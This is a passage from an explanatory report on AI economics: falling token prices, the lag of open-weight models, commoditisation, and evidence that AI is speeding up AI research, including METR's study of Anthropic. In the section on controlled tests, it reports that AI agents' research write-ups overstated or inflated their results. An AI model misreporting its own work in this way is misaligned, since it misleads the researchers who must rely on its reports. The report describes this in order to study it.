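Price per token can also mislead because newer models reason at length, so they can cost less per token but more per answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by calculating the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark between April 2024 and November 2025. For a fixed score, the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in science and mathematics. There were too few programming results to establish that the cost fell at all. On the science questions,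 the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Models reached the lowest scores first, so a capability seems to get cheaper very quickly while it is new and much more slowly afterwards.

Estimates that include 2023 are higher. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of a GPT-4-class model fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years, or about 32-fold a year. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis repeated this figure in their 2026 version. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law*, reports that prices have fallen about 600-fold since 2020, but much more slowly within each price tier, probably because the models in each tier have also improved. Prices halve every 1.10 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier.

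The average price customers pay has not fallen in the same way. Throughout 2025, it stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. As each level of ability got cheaper, customers switched to better models.

### Why prices fall

*LLMs werden radikal billiger*, a German newsletter article, quotes three causes of falling prices from the 2026 version of Demirer and colleagues' paper: models that need fewer parameters for the same ability, more efficient hardware and serving, and competition. All three helped lower the price of GPT-3's level of performance. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021. By September 2024, Meta's small open-weight model Llama 3.2 3B cost $0.08, or 1/750 of that price, and scored 64% on the MMLU exam, compared with GPT-3's 44%. Llama 3.2 3B has 3 billion parameters and GPT-3 has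 175 billion, so the smaller model does about 1/58 of the arithmetic for each token. Other causes account for the remaining 13-fold fall in price. One was OpenAI's decision to cut GPT-3's price to $20 in 2022.

Small models have become this good partly because developers train them on far more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends. By August 2025, recent open-weight models were trained on about 20 times as much data per parameter as the rule suggests, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

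Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model, also helps. A student trained on ordinary text learns only that the next word after "I really like" was "chocolate". A teacher can also supply the probabilities it gave to different words, such as 50% for "chocolate", 20% for "cheese" and almost none for "gravel", so the student learns more from the same sentence. A company that distils its own large model can use all of these probabilities. A rival that buys access usually gets only the text the model writes, but that can include worked solutions to hard problems, which are expensive to get from people.

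Providers can lower the cost of running a model without making it smaller. A chip must read a model's weights from memory to produce a token, but if it processes 100 customers' requests together, it can read the weights once for all of them. Providers also store passages that customers send repeatedly, such as standing instructions, and charge much less for reusing them. They can also store the weights as less precise numbers, which take less memory. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) credits this method and an efficient design for running costs roughly a tenth of the usual level in the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

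Gundlach and colleagues compared how fast prices fell for all models and for open-weight models alone, to separate technical progress from shrinking margins. Anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. If prices fall faster when closed models are included, the difference is probably due to shrinking margins. They then divided the rate of price decline for open-weight models by the improvement in chips and attributed the rest to better algorithms.

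| Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed score | Science questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Part due to thinner margins | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Part due to cheaper chips | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Part due to better algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |

"Better algorithms" covers all technical improvements other than those in chips, including distillation and smaller models. The estimate of about threefold a year is similar in both subjects. The estimate for margins is much weaker, because the uncertainty ranges for open-weight models and all models overlap heavily. Falling margins also matter less in the long run, since a seller can give up its margin only once.

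### How far open models trail

For margins to shrink, buyers need an alternative to the leading closed models, and open-weight models are the main one. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open model was three months behind on the ECI. In July 2026 AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, published its first comparison of open and closed models in cybersecurity. The table adds later estimates.

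| Date | Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | ECI | 3 months (7 points) |
| May 2026 | ECI | 4 months (8 points) |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Furniture-assembly puzzles | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer cyber tasks, it did only as well as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. Open models may therefore be further behind on the long tasks that matter most to employers. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

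A model that trails by half a year can still be powerful. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, the next version, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

The measured lag also covers only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's loss record includes internal models that customers cannot buy, so open models trail the best closed ones by more than the measured lag. A company that wants a longer lead can get one by keeping a model for its own use.

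### Whether buyers switch

Open-weight models have many suppliers. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies running models for customers on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 by December 2025. At least ten companies offered each of 14 open models, while most closed models had only one seller.

Even open models are not yet a perfect commodity. Different companies often charge very different prices for the same model, and some run it several times as fast as others. Demirer and colleagues estimated from daily price changes that when a company cut its price for a model by 10%, use of the model through that company rose by only a little more than 10%. In a perfect commodity market, the cheapest seller would take nearly all the business. The estimate covers only the short run, and the researchers could not fully rule out that demand was also influencing prices.

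Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, but most buyers still choose closed ones. On OpenRouter, the open share of tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80% of tokens on average, at six times the price. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) cites data from the cloud company Vercel showing an open share of 29% on its platform in mid-2026.

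Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for this. Benchmarks may miss real advantages of closed models, or buyers may avoid open ones because of privacy, weaker support or unfamiliar brands. Both weaken the case for calling this a commodity market, but the second could fade as buyers gain experience. The long lead of closed models on real work would be harder to overcome.

Buyers change models often. None of OpenRouter's ten most used models in December 2025 existed in February. But buyers mostly upgrade within one company's range. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took their users mainly from older Sonnets, and MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reports that demand for new models rarely comes from a rival's customers. Most firms that use several models still give more than 90% of their work to one.

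Weighted by use, the prices of open models changed in about 10% of weeks, compared with about 1% for closed models. Anthropic, for example, priced Claude 4 Sonnet nearly the same as the version before it. Makers of closed models compete mainly by offering a better model at the same price, which requires some pricing power.

These figures probably overstate how easily most customers switch. OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, handles under 1% of the market and serves many start-ups and programmers. A bank that has connected one model to its records and trained staff to use it would have more to lose by switching.

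Machine learning meets the test of ease of use better for individuals than for businesses. Anyone can ask a chatbot a question, and OpenAI had more than 50 million paying consumers by February 2026. Businesses often need specialists to connect a model to their systems and redesign the work around it. Peterson notes that Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers to do this with customers by the end of 2027, which suggests that its product is not simple for businesses to install.

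### The argument that cheap models will catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that today's lag need not last, because diminishing returns will bring cheap models close to expensive ones even if the richest companies keep increasing their spending exponentially.

They compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that spends the same small amount on training every year. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. The gap between their losses after t years is

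gap(t) = A · C₀^(−α) · [(g_a · g_h)^(−αt) − (g_a · g_h · g_i)^(−αt)]

C₀ is the compute both start with, and A and α are constants from the scaling law, with α set to 0.155. Each year, algorithms improve by a factor g_a of 2.8 and chips by a factor g_h of 1.4, while the leader raises its spending by a factor g_i of 3.57. The table applies the formula to a starting budget of $1,000, which the paper treats as a leading budget in 2017.

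| Years elapsed | Leader's training budget | Meek model's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, because the leader has less and less reducible loss to remove. With the smaller exponent from the 2020 scaling work, the gap peaks after about ten years.

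In this theory, buyers who only want to run a model catch up with the leader faster. If running costs fall ninefold a year, a fixed budget pays for a model nine times as large each year. Under Chinchilla's rule, training data grows in proportion to model size, so that model would use 81 times as much training compute. Better algorithms raise the growth in effective compute to about 230 times a year, compared with 14 times for the leader. The buyer can soon afford to run the best model, if somebody has trained one of that size and will sell it cheaply.

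The argument depends heavily on measuring ability by loss. At year 10 the gap in loss has halved from its peak, but the meek model still has seven times as much reducible loss as the leader. If difficult abilities depend on that last small part of the loss, as OpenAI's record suggests, two models with almost equal losses could have very different abilities. Gundlach and colleagues accept that small differences could decide a contest between rivals. They are also unsure whether their analysis applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach models to do things that people cannot.

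It also assumes that the meek developer gets every new algorithm and can use it equally well. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, and some methods help mainly at large scale. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that training a large model takes difficult engineering by talented researchers, so cheap computing power would not be enough.

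The evidence so far gives the theory limited support. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had quickly closed the gap with the best models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. But scores on any test with a maximum converge once the leading models approach it. When the researchers instead used model size as a rough measure of training budget, the gap looked constant or growing.

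How closely cheap models follow the best ones can depend on the subject. *The Price of Progress* reports that, on a set of competition mathematics problems, a model that cost $0.10 to run reached the level of a $1 model about three months later. On the science questions, models under a fixed cost limit had almost stopped improving while the best models kept improving.

In 2026, two measures of how far open models lag behind the leader moved in opposite directions. The lag grew from three months to four on the ECI, while AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity, previously 6 to 10 months, had narrowed. These are imperfect tests of the theory because the makers of the best open models also have large budgets. Still, the results fit a roughly constant lag better than convergence. If time horizons double every four months, an open model with a constant four-month lag can do tasks half as long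 as the leader can, so the difference in hours keeps growing.

### The rising cost of the best performance

The best performance is getting more expensive, even as older abilities get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle to run one version of o3 on the ARC-AGI test. Such costs can rise while token prices fall. If the price falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many tokens, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

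Some of the progress on benchmarks comes from spending more to run models. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost fixed, scores on science questions improved at about half the usual rate. The slowdown was much smaller in programming and mathematics, possibly because reinforcement learning had improved models in those subjects without making them more expensive to run.

Sellers also charge far more for their largest models. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku at $0.50 per million tokens and Claude 3 Opus at $30. A buyer with an easy task could pay one-sixtieth as much as a buyer who needed the company's best model.

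The more important comparison is with the cost of human work. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, an essay on METR's time horizons, Ord asks whether the cost of a task is rising faster than its length. If an agent's tasks become twice as long and cost three times as much, the cost per hour of human work replaced rises by half. An agent that started at $10 an hour would cost about $76 an hour after five such steps, more than many of the people it might replace.

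Ord sees moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising at the frontier, but METR's data also support the opposite view. For successive leading models, the ratio of AI cost to human cost at the 50% time horizon has not risen. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon has doubled about every three months, so rising costs probably don't explain most of the progress on METR's tasks. Both sides accept that longer tasks cost more in total, but they disagree about whether the best performance is becoming unaffordable.

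### Whether cheap AI pays for better AI

Commoditisation could speed up progress by attracting more customers, or slow it by removing the profits that pay for training. Much depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in use for each 1% change in price. If elasticity is 1.1, a tenfold price cut raises use about 12.6-fold and revenue by 26%. If it is 0.8, use rises only 6.3-fold and revenue falls by 37%.

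*Photons = Tokens* argues optimistically that each tenfold cut in the cost of AI expands the market more than tenfold, and compares cheaper AI with a more efficient steam engine. Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run price elasticity of demand only just above 1. Part of that response comes from customers moving between sellers, which adds nothing to total use, so the elasticity of the whole market is probably lower. Peterson reports that on Vercel's platform, use of OpenAI's models nearly doubled between June and July 2026, while the value of that use at published prices rose by only about 15%.

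Short-run estimates leave out the new products that people build once a capability becomes cheap enough. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown very quickly while the price of any fixed capability has fallen steeply. Better models probably account for much of this growth, because they can do work that customers previously could not buy at any price.

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) gives a formula for the price buyers will pay:

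p = ω · f(q) − δ · t

Here q is the model's quality, t is the number of tokens sold, and f converts quality into value. The constants ω and δ set how much buyers value quality and how quickly the price falls as the seller supplies more. A company can charge more by improving its model, as long as f keeps rising enough to cover the cost. If buyers decide that existing models are good enough, f flattens and they have no reason to pay for a better one. This has already happened for some uses. On OpenRouter, people mostly choose cheap, less capable models for translation, but use models close to the best available for programming.

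A company's lead over open models limits how long it can earn more than its running costs. For example, a model that costs $1 billion to develop and earns $200 million a month above its running costs pays for itself in five months. If an open model matched it after four months and took all its customers, the developer would lose $200 million. In practice, many customers stay, which gives the developer more time to recover its costs.

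Investors are counting on many years of profit from OpenAI and Anthropic. Peterson calculated the annual revenue the two companies would need in ten years to justify their spring 2026 valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion. The companies would need a combined $2.79 trillion if investors want a 15% yearly return and the companies eventually keep 25% of revenue as cash, or $733 billion with a 10% return and a 40% cash margin. In the first case, about three quarters of their value comes from cash they would earn after the tenth year.

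Such margins are hard to reconcile with a true commodity market, where competition would push prices close to cost. The companies also have large bills whatever happens to prices. Anthropic had at least $518 billion in infrastructure commitments over about a decade, roughly 80% of which it could not cancel or would owe regardless of use. At low margins, it would need enormous sales to pay for these commitments.

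The companies are therefore looking for income beyond selling tokens. OpenAI has sold advertising, taken a stake in a company that owns service businesses and proposed charging for results in scientific work. If a model helps discover a drug, a share of the drug's sales could be worth far more than the tokens used. This income could keep paying for research even if access to models became very cheap. But it would give companies a reason to keep their best models for their own use instead of selling them to competitors.

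So far, cheap AI has not deprived the leading developers of funding, because customers have spent what they saved on better models. Open-weight developers depend on that spending too, since they often train on the leaders' outputs and use their published methods. If the leaders could no longer pay for larger advances, their rivals might catch up within a year and then have no stronger model to distil. Prices would keep falling for a while, and machine learning would become more of a commodity while its progress slowed.

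## AI systems speeding up AI research

Leading developers spend much of the money they raise on research, and their own models now do a growing share of that work. If better models help researchers find the next improvement sooner, gains compound because each one speeds up later ones. Even then, progress will accelerate only if AI's contribution grows faster than the research gets harder.

### A model of the feedback

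Economists describe this race with a formula for the growth rate of software quality, A:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

R is the combined research effort of people and AI, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the rate of progress, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, progress is half as fast once the software is four times as good.

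If AI does the research, and software ten times as good supplies ten times as much effort, then R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises over time if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. The feedback by itself gives ordinary exponential growth only if the two are exactly equal. The table shows one case on each side of this threshold, assuming that the first tenfold improvement takes a year.

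| Tenfold improvement | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 6 months | 24 months |
| Third | 3 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 1.5 months | 96 months |

In the middle column, the extra effort from a tenfold improvement speeds progress up by a factor of 6.3 (10^0.8), while the added difficulty slows it by a factor of 3.2 (10^0.5), so progress becomes twice as fast. Each step takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many steps would fit into two years. Real research would hit some other limit first. In the right column, AI does all the research and progress still slows. Without AI's help it would slow much more, with each step taking 6.3 times as long as the last.

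Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. Suppose a laboratory also adds staff and chips at a steady exponential rate, and AI multiplies what they can do in proportion to A. With the exponents in the right column, progress settles into exponential growth at about 2.7 times the rate it would have without AI. That is enough to support a twenty-year exponential forecast, provided the staff and chips keep growing.

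The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that even full automation of research would not set one off if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, or if the work ran short of something AI could not supply.

### Why research gets harder

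Moore's law is the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Chipmakers kept doubling transistor counts for decades, but each doubling took more research. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues documented this pattern in 2020 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. If each doubling takes 10% more research than the last, the twentieth takes about six times as much as the first. Transistor counts would still follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart, as long as budgets grew enough to pay for the extra research.

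Studies of software and AI algorithms also suggest that past improvements do not speed up later ones enough for progress to accelerate on its own. Any acceleration would have to come from an additional feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce better models, which then search for better algorithms.

The strength of that loop is the product of two elasticities. The first is the percentage rise in research ability when algorithms improve by 1%, and the second is the percentage rise in the rate of discovery when research ability improves by 1%. In the middle column of the table, these are 1 and 0.8. If better algorithms raised research ability only half as much, the loop's strength would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, which is less than β, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up.

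### The limit set by experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and thinking faster does not make a training run finish sooner. If a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a month and AI lets its staff propose 1,000 instead of 100, they can still run only 100. Choosing the best 100 helps, but much less than running all 1,000 would.

How much AI systems can speed up AI research depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. If thinking and experiments contribute equally and can partly replace each other (the Cobb-Douglas formula in economics), ten times the thinking gives √10, or about 3.2, times the progress. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing, extra thinking adds nothing without more computing. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this substitutability in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on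 OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Four companies are a small sample, and the data end before coding agents came into wide use, so they may be a poor guide to how a laboratory full of agents would use its chips.

Better algorithms ease the shortage by reducing the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. A laboratory that triples its efficiency can run three times as many small experiments on the same machines. This helps less if a method's advantage appears only in large models, as the Transformer's did. Researchers then have to test their ideas on larger models as the frontier advances, which uses up some of the compute saved.

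Human labour could become a bottleneck in the same way. If AI did 95% of research work instantly and people still had to do the other 5% at their old speed, research could go at most 20 times as fast. If people had to do 20%, it could go at most five times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives code review as an example, since people may not be able to read code as quickly as the company's models write it.

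### How close the feedback is to the threshold

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates whether current AI could sustain the acceleration of AI research without more staff or chips. Each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, the paper estimates that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived.

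ECI scores have recently risen by about 16.6 points a year. At that pace, research productivity would multiply by about 4.2 in a year if each point raised it by 9%, and by about 10 if each point raised it by 15%. So AI could already be helping researchers a great deal and still be well short of the threshold.

The 9% figure comes largely from engineers' reports of their own productivity, which are weak evidence, and the economists think the return has been rising. In a July note for METR (2026), two of them called the estimate "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also listed reasons an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data, chips and experiments, but found none of the evidence overwhelming.

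AI might also become very good at improving algorithms without improving as much at other work. Progress on research benchmarks could then accelerate while agents in hospitals or law firms improved slowly. Progress would compound strongly, but in a much narrower ability than most people mean when they forecast exponential progress.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment,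 but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which also covers the company's unreleased models. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds a figure that METR calculated from the private version of a risk report Anthropic issued in August.

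| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Growth in AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Growth in AECI, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Growth with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| One indicator in Anthropic's private risk report | 1.97 |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |

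Over twelve months, Anthropic made progress at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier pace. That estimate includes the contribution of unreleased models. Mowshowitz compares it with the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic published with an earlier model, and attributes the increase to the newer internal models.

The figure of 1.4 for all developers is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their true ability, in which case part of the apparent speed-up is only the scores catching up, and the real acceleration is less than 1.9. It also suggests that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which could make comparisons between companies misleading. This second explanation is more compatible with real acceleration.

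METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. METR thinks other causes probably contributed to the acceleration when it began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently rules out one alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

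Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend but not the main evidence about its cause. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could disclose that it relied on redacted evidence, and it acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% figure is therefore an expert judgement by people who saw a great deal of evidence, and nobody outside the two organisations can reproduce it.

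Even so, Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that an outside study matters because most information about the technology and its risks comes from the companies that build it. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below twofold and added that it might plausibly have exceeded that.

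Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as at least twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A forecast of progress depends much more on whether AI caused the increase than on whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1, because further improvements in AI can be expected to increase the pace again only if AI caused the first increase.

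### Whether reasoning models explain the speed-up

nostalgebraist thinks that Anthropic may simply have got the same boost from reasoning models as OpenAI, a year later. When progress across the industry sped up in 2024, nearly all of the change came from OpenAI. Its models then led the field for a while, so the industry's record was almost the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not speed up that year. Their turn came in late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled, and Anthropic took over the lead.

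Each company has doubled its pace only once, so the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it did at first. It would be if reasoning models had doubled the pace in 2024 and AI assistance had doubled it again in 2025.

This is a serious alternative, and it fits fairly well with METR's lower estimate for all developers. It also fits METR's view that the acceleration in late 2025 had other causes. But METR says that AI accounts for most of what sustains the acceleration now. Its reasons for believing this are in the redacted evidence. Large-scale reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration, with AI assistance becoming the main cause as the models improved.

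OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so if agents greatly speed up research, OpenAI's models should show a second acceleration in 2026. Their pretraining loss did begin to fall much faster that year, but broader capability indices did not depart sharply from their trends. The faster fall in loss may reflect delayed research, as gw suggested, so this partial test remains inconclusive.

A second criticism concerns the shape of Anthropic's curve. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits well. Mythos is in a larger class of model than its predecessors, so the jump could be a one-time gain from size. dprkay accepts METR's argument that a jump alone cannot explain the data. Separating the jump from the later growth would still lower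 the lasting rate from 1.9 to 1.63 times the earlier one, which reduces the increase by about a third. There are too few models, several of them from the same family, to tell which description is right.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic has published a more direct measure of its staff's output. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's systems as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code was released in February 2025. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

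Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies. Writing code is only part of research, which also requires people to choose questions, interpret results and talk to colleagues. If code and everything else matter equally, output is

output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If the amount of code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that the gain for each researcher was more than twofold in every model he tried, as long as the new code is as useful per line as the old.

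Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. The weak point is the condition about useful code, because AI often writes longer code than people do for the same job. If its code is 1.5 times as long, and half of what remains after adjusting for length has little value, the amount of useful code has risen only about 2.7-fold, and the same formula gives a gain of 1.6.

Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic presents it as work that would not otherwise have happened. If no manager would have spent four years of an engineer's time on these fixes, they were worth less to the company than four years of other engineering.

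Surveys give higher figures. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff at Anthropic was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a fourfold gain very unlikely if it means that AI is worth as much as having every employee think, write and hold meetings four times as fast. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought it had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down.

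### How much faster researchers would have to work

These disputed figures matter because doubling progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result. She works at METR but did not take part in the study.

Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute, and AI assistance mainly speeds up progress in algorithms. If algorithms normally provide 60% of the growth and compute 40%, algorithms must improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall growth rate while compute grows at its old rate (0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 ≈ 2). Cotra gives a range of two to three times.

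Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments grows as before, labour has to speed up by the square of the required gain. A 2.7-fold gain therefore needs labour to speed up about sevenfold, and Cotra's range becomes four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the speedup in labour must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra allows for several months of this and arrives at roughly tenfold. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from the latest internal models.

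By the same arithmetic, the labour gain of 2.8 from the evidence on code would make algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast and capability grow about 1.4 times as fast, noticeably less than METR's estimate of two. The code figure covers only the second quarter and excludes help with other work, so AI may have become much more useful by October. Still, a tenfold gain depends on several assumptions, and its agreement with the staff's own estimate is only modest support because such estimates have been very unreliable.

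### What agents can do in controlled tests

Anthropic's tests show very rapid progress on research with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without changing what the code does. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

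In another experiment, AI agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents proposed and ran all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

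Results are weaker on problems that people have already worked on for a long time. METR compares agents with people using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person would achieve as much as the agent. On smaller budgets, the agent achieves more. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, where it estimates that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents' horizons were between zero and $3,000. The apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only random variation in training times. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR judged only about 70% of the best models' changes fit to merge.

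*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers an explanation for this pattern. It compares an agent to a robot that quickly picks every apple within its reach. A second robot with the same reach adds nothing, and someone else has to climb for the rest. An agent can therefore beat a person on a $1,000 budget but not do twice as well on $2,000. A new model with a longer reach would find more, so the feedback may depend on how much each generation extends the reach.

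Agents have also done poorly when asked to invent something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models came closer but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the method.

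Kirgis and colleagues found a similar division of skill in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected both results. The agents also inflated their write-ups, so a laboratory that delegates research to them needs its own researchers to check what they report. The study was small, covering only those two questions and one training method.

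Anthropic could still be getting a large speed-up despite these failures, because the tests gave agents the whole job, while the company's staff choose the questions and reject bad results. Anthropic argues that this arrangement is enough to keep gains compounding. In its view, ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which its models do well. This is a good argument for fast progress over the next few years, but it is less convincing over twenty, when developers would probably need several inventions on the scale of the Transformer, and the agents in Epoch AI's test could not match even one recent training method.

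## How long earlier exponential trends lasted

The cost of several technologies fell exponentially for twenty years or more before AI could help design them. Economists have collected enough of these records to test how far ahead such trends are useful for forecasting.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip. Researchers now also use the name for any cost that falls exponentially over time.

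Wright's law relates cost to production instead of time. Each time cumulative output (the number of units ever made) doubles, the cost per unit falls by the same percentage. Theodore Wright proposed the rule in 1936, based on a study of aircraft factories. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only how workers' experience and better tools made a fixed design cheaper to manufacture. Later researchers applied the rule to products whose designs also improve.

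In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each rule to data up to a past date, then compared its forecasts with actual later costs. Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison.

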